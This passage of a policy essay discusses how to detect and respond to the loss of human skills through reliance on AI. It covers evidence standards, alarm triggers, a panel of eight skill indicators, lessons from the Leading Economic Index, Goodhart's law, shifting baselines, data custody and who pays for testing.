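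The claim that the loss is practically irreversible depends on how the model treats learning. If people have no skill left and stop using AI altogether, the equation predicts that they will regain half of full capability after about 4.6/α. If the α of 0.013 from the PISA data is read as a yearly rate, that is about 350 years. Yet children start with no mathematics and learn a good deal of it within ten years, because they have teachers and textbooks. Such a slow recovery is plausible only for a society that has also lost its teachers and textbooks.

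Park and colleagues suggest watching for critical slowing down as a warning, but this may not work even in their own simulation. There, random variation pushes people into dependence before the underlying equations reach their tipping point, and transitions of that kind can happen without any slowing.

They also simulated a rule that people do 20% of their tasks without AI. When K was 0.90, the rule raised average capability by 92%, from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still only just above the 0.3 threshold they use for collapse elsewhere in the paper.

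### How much evidence to demand

Nobody knows how likely reliance on AI is to make a society lose its ability to run its own affairs. People therefore disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it restricts anything.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding more evidence can be a way to delay action. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", fifteen years after Doll and Hill published their first study linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer used much the same argument against action on climate change. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries benefited from such delays, and AI companies fund and carry out much of the research on their own products.

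This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it does not show that every request for evidence is a pretext. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the same two industries as examples but say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. They also argue that evidence should include models, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. For example, they point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

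Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to delay some substantive rules, such as a ban, but it strengthens the case for process rules that produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of powerful models, reporting of serious incidents, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In the ministry's case, rules like these could raise the value of a trial from 1, when it reveals nothing, to 2.6.

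One objection is that the paperwork is a burden, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding items. Another is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones, but they answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. A bigger limitation for slow social harms is that the 15 measures apply mainly to AI developers, whereas skills are lost in schools, hospitals and offices. None of the measures would specifically require anyone to test how well people perform without AI.

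*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues for deferring work on some risks. For most technologies it recommends "observe and mitigate", which means releasing them in stages and tightening safeguards as problems appear. It rejects this approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, because society cannot safely wait to observe them. But it would still defer work on risks that would require AI abilities not yet in sight, because later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, and safeguards are easier to design once people know how the abilities work.

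The argument depends on AI improving without sudden large jumps, so that people can see a risk coming. Gradual improvement is less reassuring about skills, because the harm AI causes can stay hidden for years even while its progress is visible. Deferral must still satisfy L + A < N. The paper does not claim that gradual disempowerment passes this test, and leaves the subject out as likely to need a separate approach.

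A government that defers a decision about a risk may still have to start preparing for that decision now, because institutions can take a long time to build. *Radical Optionality* argues, for example, that governments will need years to develop the capacity to oversee transformative AI, and so cannot wait until it exists to start.

### Resilience without reliable probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to calculations like the ministry's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis because there are no similar past events or precise models to derive them from. They would rather governments reduce the uncertainty and choose policies that still help if their assumptions turn out wrong.

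A range for the probability of danger is enough for the ministry to decide. With the 80% and 20% indicator, waiting is the best choice if that probability is between about 15% and 57%. The ministry should switch now if it is lower and never switch if it is higher. Two officials who estimate 20% and 40% should therefore both choose to wait. The range doesn't settle a disagreement between 20% and 0.1%, and opinions about AI often differ that much.

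Resilience offers a way around some of this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term for a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. Suppose the ministry could switch now but pay 1 to keep a small version of the college open, which would reduce the loss from 20 to 5. The plan is worth

1 + 5 − 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 4.

That is as good as waiting for perfect information. It is also better than switching without the college if the probability of danger is above about 7%, so people with quite different estimates could support it. Narayanan and Kapoor include early warning systems among the measures that would help whatever happens with AI, so this complements monitoring rather than replacing it.

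Resilience is hard to sustain. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in it. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money, while restricting a few AI companies can look easier. Kapoor and Narayanan think precaution is sometimes justified, but they want stronger reasons for it because it limits people's freedom before anyone has shown harm. Their examples are mostly cyberattacks and biological weapons, where failures are visible. A college whose graduates have nothing to do for twenty years is an obvious target for budget cuts, and if it closes, the potential loss returns to 20.

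### Automatic triggers and periodic reviews

An alarm can set off a response automatically or prompt people to review the evidence. Automatic triggers are faster and give interested parties less chance to argue an alarm away. But Sarma and colleagues are wary of using AI capabilities as "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, people dispute its significance when AI crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

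Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the ministry's test has a 20% false alarm rate each year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 67%. To keep the five-year figure at 20%, the ministry would have to reduce the yearly rate to just over 4%, and it would then miss more real cases each year.

Reviews allow for judgement, and they worked well for the Montreal Protocol. But a review every four years can delay a response by up to four years, and it may end with a request for another study. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining regular assessment with explicit triggers for rethinking assumptions, for example if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to be ready to replace both the measure and the threshold value.

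The right timing also varies by subject. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies release those systems, but would base help for displaced workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. They warn that governments must still set up retraining and benefit systems years in advance.

The ministry could let an alarm trigger the steps it can undo, but hold a review before deciding whether to close the college, which it cannot undo. A single alarm would automatically stop the system from spreading to new regions and guarantee the college's budget, both for a year. It would also start a review with a fixed deadline, mainly to look for independent evidence that could move the probability from 50% towards 80% or back to 20%. Closing the college would always require an explicit decision, so it would stay open if the review ran late.

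## Assembling a set of indicators and keeping it reliable

A review can start only if somebody has been taking measurements. No single indicator is reliable enough on its own, so a monitoring programme needs several that cover different steps between AI use and the final harm. These indicators also have to stay comparable for decades, which is longer than most tests, companies and government data projects last.

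### Eight indicators for human capacities

Suppose the outcome is a profession that can no longer do or check an important task for itself, and cannot relearn it at acceptable cost. The table lists eight indicators, starting with the suspected cause.

| Indicator | Place in the causal chain | Who holds the data | How often | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use: share of each task done with AI | Suspected cause | AI companies, employers | Monthly | Partly |
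| Unaided practice: hours or cases per person | Practice | Employers | Quarterly | In a few safety-critical jobs |
| Teaching: courses and exams that require the task without AI | Supply of new skill | Universities, professional bodies | Yearly | Records exist, but nobody compiles them |
| Unassisted performance: scores with the tool off | Skill | Professional bodies | Yearly | Only in trials |
| Time to competence: weeks newcomers need to reach a fixed unaided standard | Ability to relearn | Colleges, teaching hospitals | Every three years | No |
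| Error-catching: share of planted errors caught | Ability to check AI | Employers, regulators | Quarterly | In airport security |
| Recovery drills: time needed to restore normal output without AI | Ability to take over | Firms, public agencies | Yearly | No |
| Population skills: reading, mathematics, adult literacy | Skill across society | OECD, governments | Every 4 to 10 years | Yes |

The next table gives each indicator's likely lead over the outcome, its main weakness and a reading that would justify a review.

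| Indicator | Likely lead | Main way it misleads | Reading that prompts a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | 10 to 25 years | Heavy use may do no harm | AI does over 80% of a task that people must be able to take over |
| Unaided practice | 10 to 20 years | People log only easy cases | A quarter of staff fall below a set minimum |
| Teaching | 10 to 20 years | A course keeps its name but drops the content | One course in five drops the task within five years |
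| Unassisted performance | 5 to 15 years | People try less without the tool | Scores fall below the baseline by twice their normal yearly variation |
| Time to competence | 5 to 15 years | Different people enter the profession | The time rises by half |
| Error-catching | 2 to 10 years | Planted errors are easier than real ones | The catch rate falls by 10 points with no fall in false alarms |
| Recovery drills | 0 to 5 years | Offices borrow help that a wider failure would remove | Recovery takes longer than the work can safely wait |
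| Population skills | Unknown | Many other causes affect scores | Skills that people delegate to AI fall faster than others, two rounds running |

The lead times and review levels are rough judgements, because nobody has seen this outcome happen. The indicators with the longest lead times are the weakest evidence. A rise in AI use might come twenty years before any harm, and the harm might never happen, whereas a failed drill is already a serious problem. Loss of influence would need its own indicators, such as the number of all-human coalitions on important boards.

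Nuclear power has the most complete version of the practice indicator. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe the American rules, which require a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty, and every operator takes a yearly operating test. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, but this requirement doesn't measure how much they fly by hand. The aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying in 2013, but in 2016 a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

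New measures can sometimes use existing surveys. Šucha proposes tracking people's sustained attention and their independence in making decisions, among other capacities, partly through PISA and the European Social Survey. This would save the cost of recruiting a new sample, but new results would come no more often than the surveys are run.

### The record of the Leading Economic Index

Politicians and journalists would find one number easier to follow than eight. Economists have long used one, the Leading Economic Index for the United States, published by the Conference Board, a business research group. It combines ten monthly series, including building permits, share prices, new claims for unemployment insurance and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Statisticians scale the series so that the most volatile ones don't dominate, then add up their monthly changes.

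According to The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024), the leading index turns about seven months before the economy does. Its recession rule requires both that the index be falling faster than a set rate over six months and that most of its components be weakening.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, report that the revised index turned before the economy at every peak and trough since 1959. In 1991 the economists Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch found that the revised index helped to predict industrial production, but the versions available at the time had not. They suspected that statisticians had chosen components because they fitted the past. McGuckin and Ozyildirim reply that most changes had other motives, such as better data, and that the versions available at the time did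 improve forecasts of a broader measure of the economy. They concede that the components chosen in 1996 removed two false signals from the record.

The index then gave a false recession signal. In December 2022, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) gave the Conference Board's forecast that a recession would begin around the end of that year or early in 2023, but none did. The Conference Board withdrew the signal in February 2024. According to Reuters (2024), it had been in place since the summer of 2022. The leading index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row, one month short of the record set around the 2008 financial crisis, as Yardeni QuickTakes noted. An index of current economic conditions was at a record high. The leading index was still falling at an annual rate of about 6%, fast enough to meet the first condition, but six of its ten components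 had made positive contributions over the previous six months.

The index probably failed partly because four of its ten components track manufacturing, which is only about a tenth of the American economy. The recession signal appeared again in 2025, but the economy grew by 2.1% that year. By July 2026 the index's six-month growth rate had turned positive for the first time in over four years, and The Conference Board (2026) expected the expansion to continue. Haver Analytics' *Composite Index Of Leading Indicators* (2023) cites research in which nearly half of the downturns predicted by such indices did not happen.

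Economists could see within two years that the 2022 forecast was wrong, but a false alarm or false reassurance about human skills might go undetected for decades.

### One index or a panel

A composite index can be better than any of its parts. McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz (2003), in *A More Timely and Useful Index of Leading Indicators*, point out that recessions have different causes, so an indicator that predicts one may miss the next. Averaging eight equally noisy indicators also reduces the noise by a factor of √8 if their noise is independent. If all eight decline at the same rate, the formula for detection time gives half the wait for a single indicator, about 5½ years instead of 11 for the annual skills test described earlier.

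If only one of the eight indicators declines, however, the average falls one-eighth as fast as that indicator, and detection takes about 22 years, twice as long as with the indicator alone. An average of eight is faster than a single indicator only when at least three decline together. In a causal chain, that many may not decline together until late. Practice could decline years before scores fall, and scores could fall years before an office fails a drill, so averaging in the later indicators while they are still steady would hide the early warning.

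A total can also hide a bottleneck. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, a large AI conference, where submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to reach decisions, rose by only 32%, so each had about 14 papers instead of 12. The number of reviewers more than doubled over the same period, so counting reviewers alone would have suggested that the conference had spare capacity.

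The weights in an index are also hard to choose. Economists can check theirs against several recessions, but no such check is possible for a harm that has never run its course. The experts at the workshop on online platforms also distrusted elaborate indices for practical reasons. Sigerson and colleagues report that decision-makers need to know why an index moved, and lose trust in it when nobody can explain the change.

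A panel of separate measures is therefore the better choice for lost skills, but it produces more false alarms. If eight independent indicators each have a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 34% chance that at least one gives a false alarm and about a 6% chance that two or more do. A programme could check the data after one alarm and start a full review after two. This resembles the second condition of the Conference Board's rule, which counts how many components are weakening without weighting them by importance. Averaging is still useful within one step of the chain, for example to combine several tests of the same skill.

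### Measures that become targets

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law applies to any measure that affects pay, funding or reputation, because people find ways to improve the measure without improving what it stands for.

The error-catching indicator is an easy target. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of planted errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct work. If their manager starts to reward catches, they can simply reject more. Gan and Gan recommend a measure from signal detection theory that accounts for this:

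d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The original reviewers have a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If they become more suspicious and reject 20% of correct work, their catch rate rises to 79%, but d′ is still 1.645. They are no better at telling good work from bad.

The adenoma detection rate has a similar weakness, because a doctor judged on it gains nothing by looking for a second growth after finding the first. Also recording the number of growths found per examination would reveal whether doctors stop looking after the first, and would help interpret the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that critics of the Polish colonoscopy study pointed out that this number did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

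When test scores stop reflecting the skill they are meant to measure, they usually rise on a familiar test but not on a new test of the same skill. Examiners can look for this by keeping a large bank of unpublished questions and rotating them. Suppose each year's test has 40 questions, including ten repeated from earlier years to keep the scale constant. If scores rise on the repeated questions but not on the 30 new ones, which examiners have matched for difficulty in advance, the repeated questions have probably leaked and should be retired. Testing a random sample anonymously also helps, because nobody then has much to gain from a high score.

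### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline", in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. A large loss then looks like a series of small ones. In one survey, old fishers remembered catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers did on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

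The same could happen to a profession. If each generation is 10% less skilled than the one before and compares itself only with its teachers, nobody notices a loss of more than 10%. After four generations the profession has lost 34% of its skill. Exams may not reveal this if examiners set the pass mark so that 70% of each generation passes. It is a warning sign if today's examiners give old exam scripts much higher marks than the original examiners did.

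The remedy is to archive a fixed baseline. It should include the questions, the raw answers, marked examples and recordings of people at work, since later examiners can't re-mark a table of average scores. Each year, examiners could mark a mix of archived and new answers without knowing which are which.

Professions should collect these baselines now, while people who trained without AI are still at work. If careers last forty years, then by late 2032 a quarter of a profession's members will have qualified after ChatGPT's release. The baselines are already imperfect, because many older members have used AI for several years and may have lost some skill. Testing those who have used AI least would help, although they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

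Šucha suggests spending the first three years of a programme measuring pilot groups with different exposure to AI. If exposure turns out to be unrelated to people's abilities, the case for intensive monitoring weakens. But the archive would still be worth keeping, because it is cheap to store and nobody could recreate it later.

### Changed definitions and lost data

Even a carefully run index changes its definitions. The Leading Economic Index stood at 97.4 in April 2026, according to Georgia CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the US Inched Up* (2026), and at 99.3 in May. The Conference Board (2026) had revised the whole series in between, so comparing those figures suggests a rise of 2% when the actual rise was 0.1%. It warned users that the old and new figures were not comparable and published the two versions together. The threshold in its recession rule has also changed,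 from −4.2% in The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* to −4.4% in early 2024 and −4.3% in 2026.

"AI use" will be much harder to define consistently. If a software company adds AI suggestions to its word processor, the share of accountants who use AI could jump from 50% to 95% overnight, although nobody has changed how they work. This problem typically shows up as a sudden jump on the date a new questionnaire or product is introduced. As with a change of test, the programme can correct for it by reporting results under both definitions for an overlap period.

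Users also need to know what an indicator showed before its data were revised. McGuckin and colleagues could test the economic index fairly because statisticians had archived the data available in each month since January 1989. A skills programme should likewise save a dated copy of every release and of its rules for raising an alarm, so that nobody can later make its record look better than it was.

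Data can also disappear. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many of them used to track what spread on Facebook. AI companies could also restrict access to usage records, particularly if the results became embarrassing. Delays and narrower coverage would be early signs. Public data can be interrupted too. For December 2025, The Conference Board had to estimate two parts of its index of current conditions, and it could not schedule the next release until the Census Bureau published its data.

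An independent custodian reduces this risk. A national statistics office or public archive would receive a copy of the data every month, under a law or contract that fixes the definitions and the notice a company must give before it stops supplying data. The companies would supply totals by task and industry, which protects users' privacy better than supplying conversations. The custodian should not be an employer, an AI company or the regulator responsible for the skill, because each might prefer not to publish bad news. The custodian would still depend on the companies to count honestly, so it would need the right to audit them.

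### Who would pay

Testing a skill costs much less than maintaining it. Suppose a profession of 50,000 people tests 1,000 of them for four hours each year. At £60 an hour, their time would cost £240,000, or about £5 per member of the profession, plus the cost of writing and marking the test. If all 50,000 practised without AI for two hours a month, they would spend 1.2 million hours a year, worth £72 million. They would still get work done while practising, but if AI would have halved the time that work took, the lost output would be worth about £36 million, or 150 times the cost of the staff time for testing.

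Employers won't necessarily pay for this voluntarily. Gan and Gan simulate organisations that use an automated checker and can also keep their staff in practice. With the best checker, an organisation keeps no routine practice, and it detects 99% of errors while the checker works but only 22% when the checker first fails. Guaranteeing at least 50% detection during failures would raise its costs by about 15%. In another simulation, with a less accurate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the incentive to neglect practice is realistic wherever patients or customers bear most of the harm.

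A reasonable division of the costs would have all employers pay for staff time, since they receive the savings from AI. AI companies would pay to prepare their usage data. Governments would pay for population surveys and the archive, because these benefit everyone and no single employer has a reason to fund them.

Testing can also burden the people tested. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which it randomly chose whether software developers could use AI on each task. More developers than before were unwilling to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to this reluctance.

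Such refusals would bias a skills indicator as well. Suppose half of a profession uses AI heavily and would score 60 without it, while the other half would score 70, for a true average of 65. If 40% of the heavy users and 10% of the others refuse the test, the measured average is 66. That one-point error is as large as three years of decline at 0.3 points a year, and a rising refusal rate could hide a real decline. The programme should publish its refusal rate with every result, pay people properly for their time and keep the test short.

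Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without are enough for a fairly rough estimate of d′. At five minutes a case, one reviewer would need almost 17 hours. Twenty reviewers could share the cases and finish in 50 minutes each, but this would estimate d′ only for the team as a whole.

Making the test compulsory would prevent refusals, but if people could lose their jobs over a poor score, they would prepare for the test and it would become a target. Anonymous results avoid this, but then a tester who finds that one doctor misses most tumours cannot tell the hospital which doctor it is. Professions where identifying individuals matters need a separate licensing test, like the one reactor operators take.
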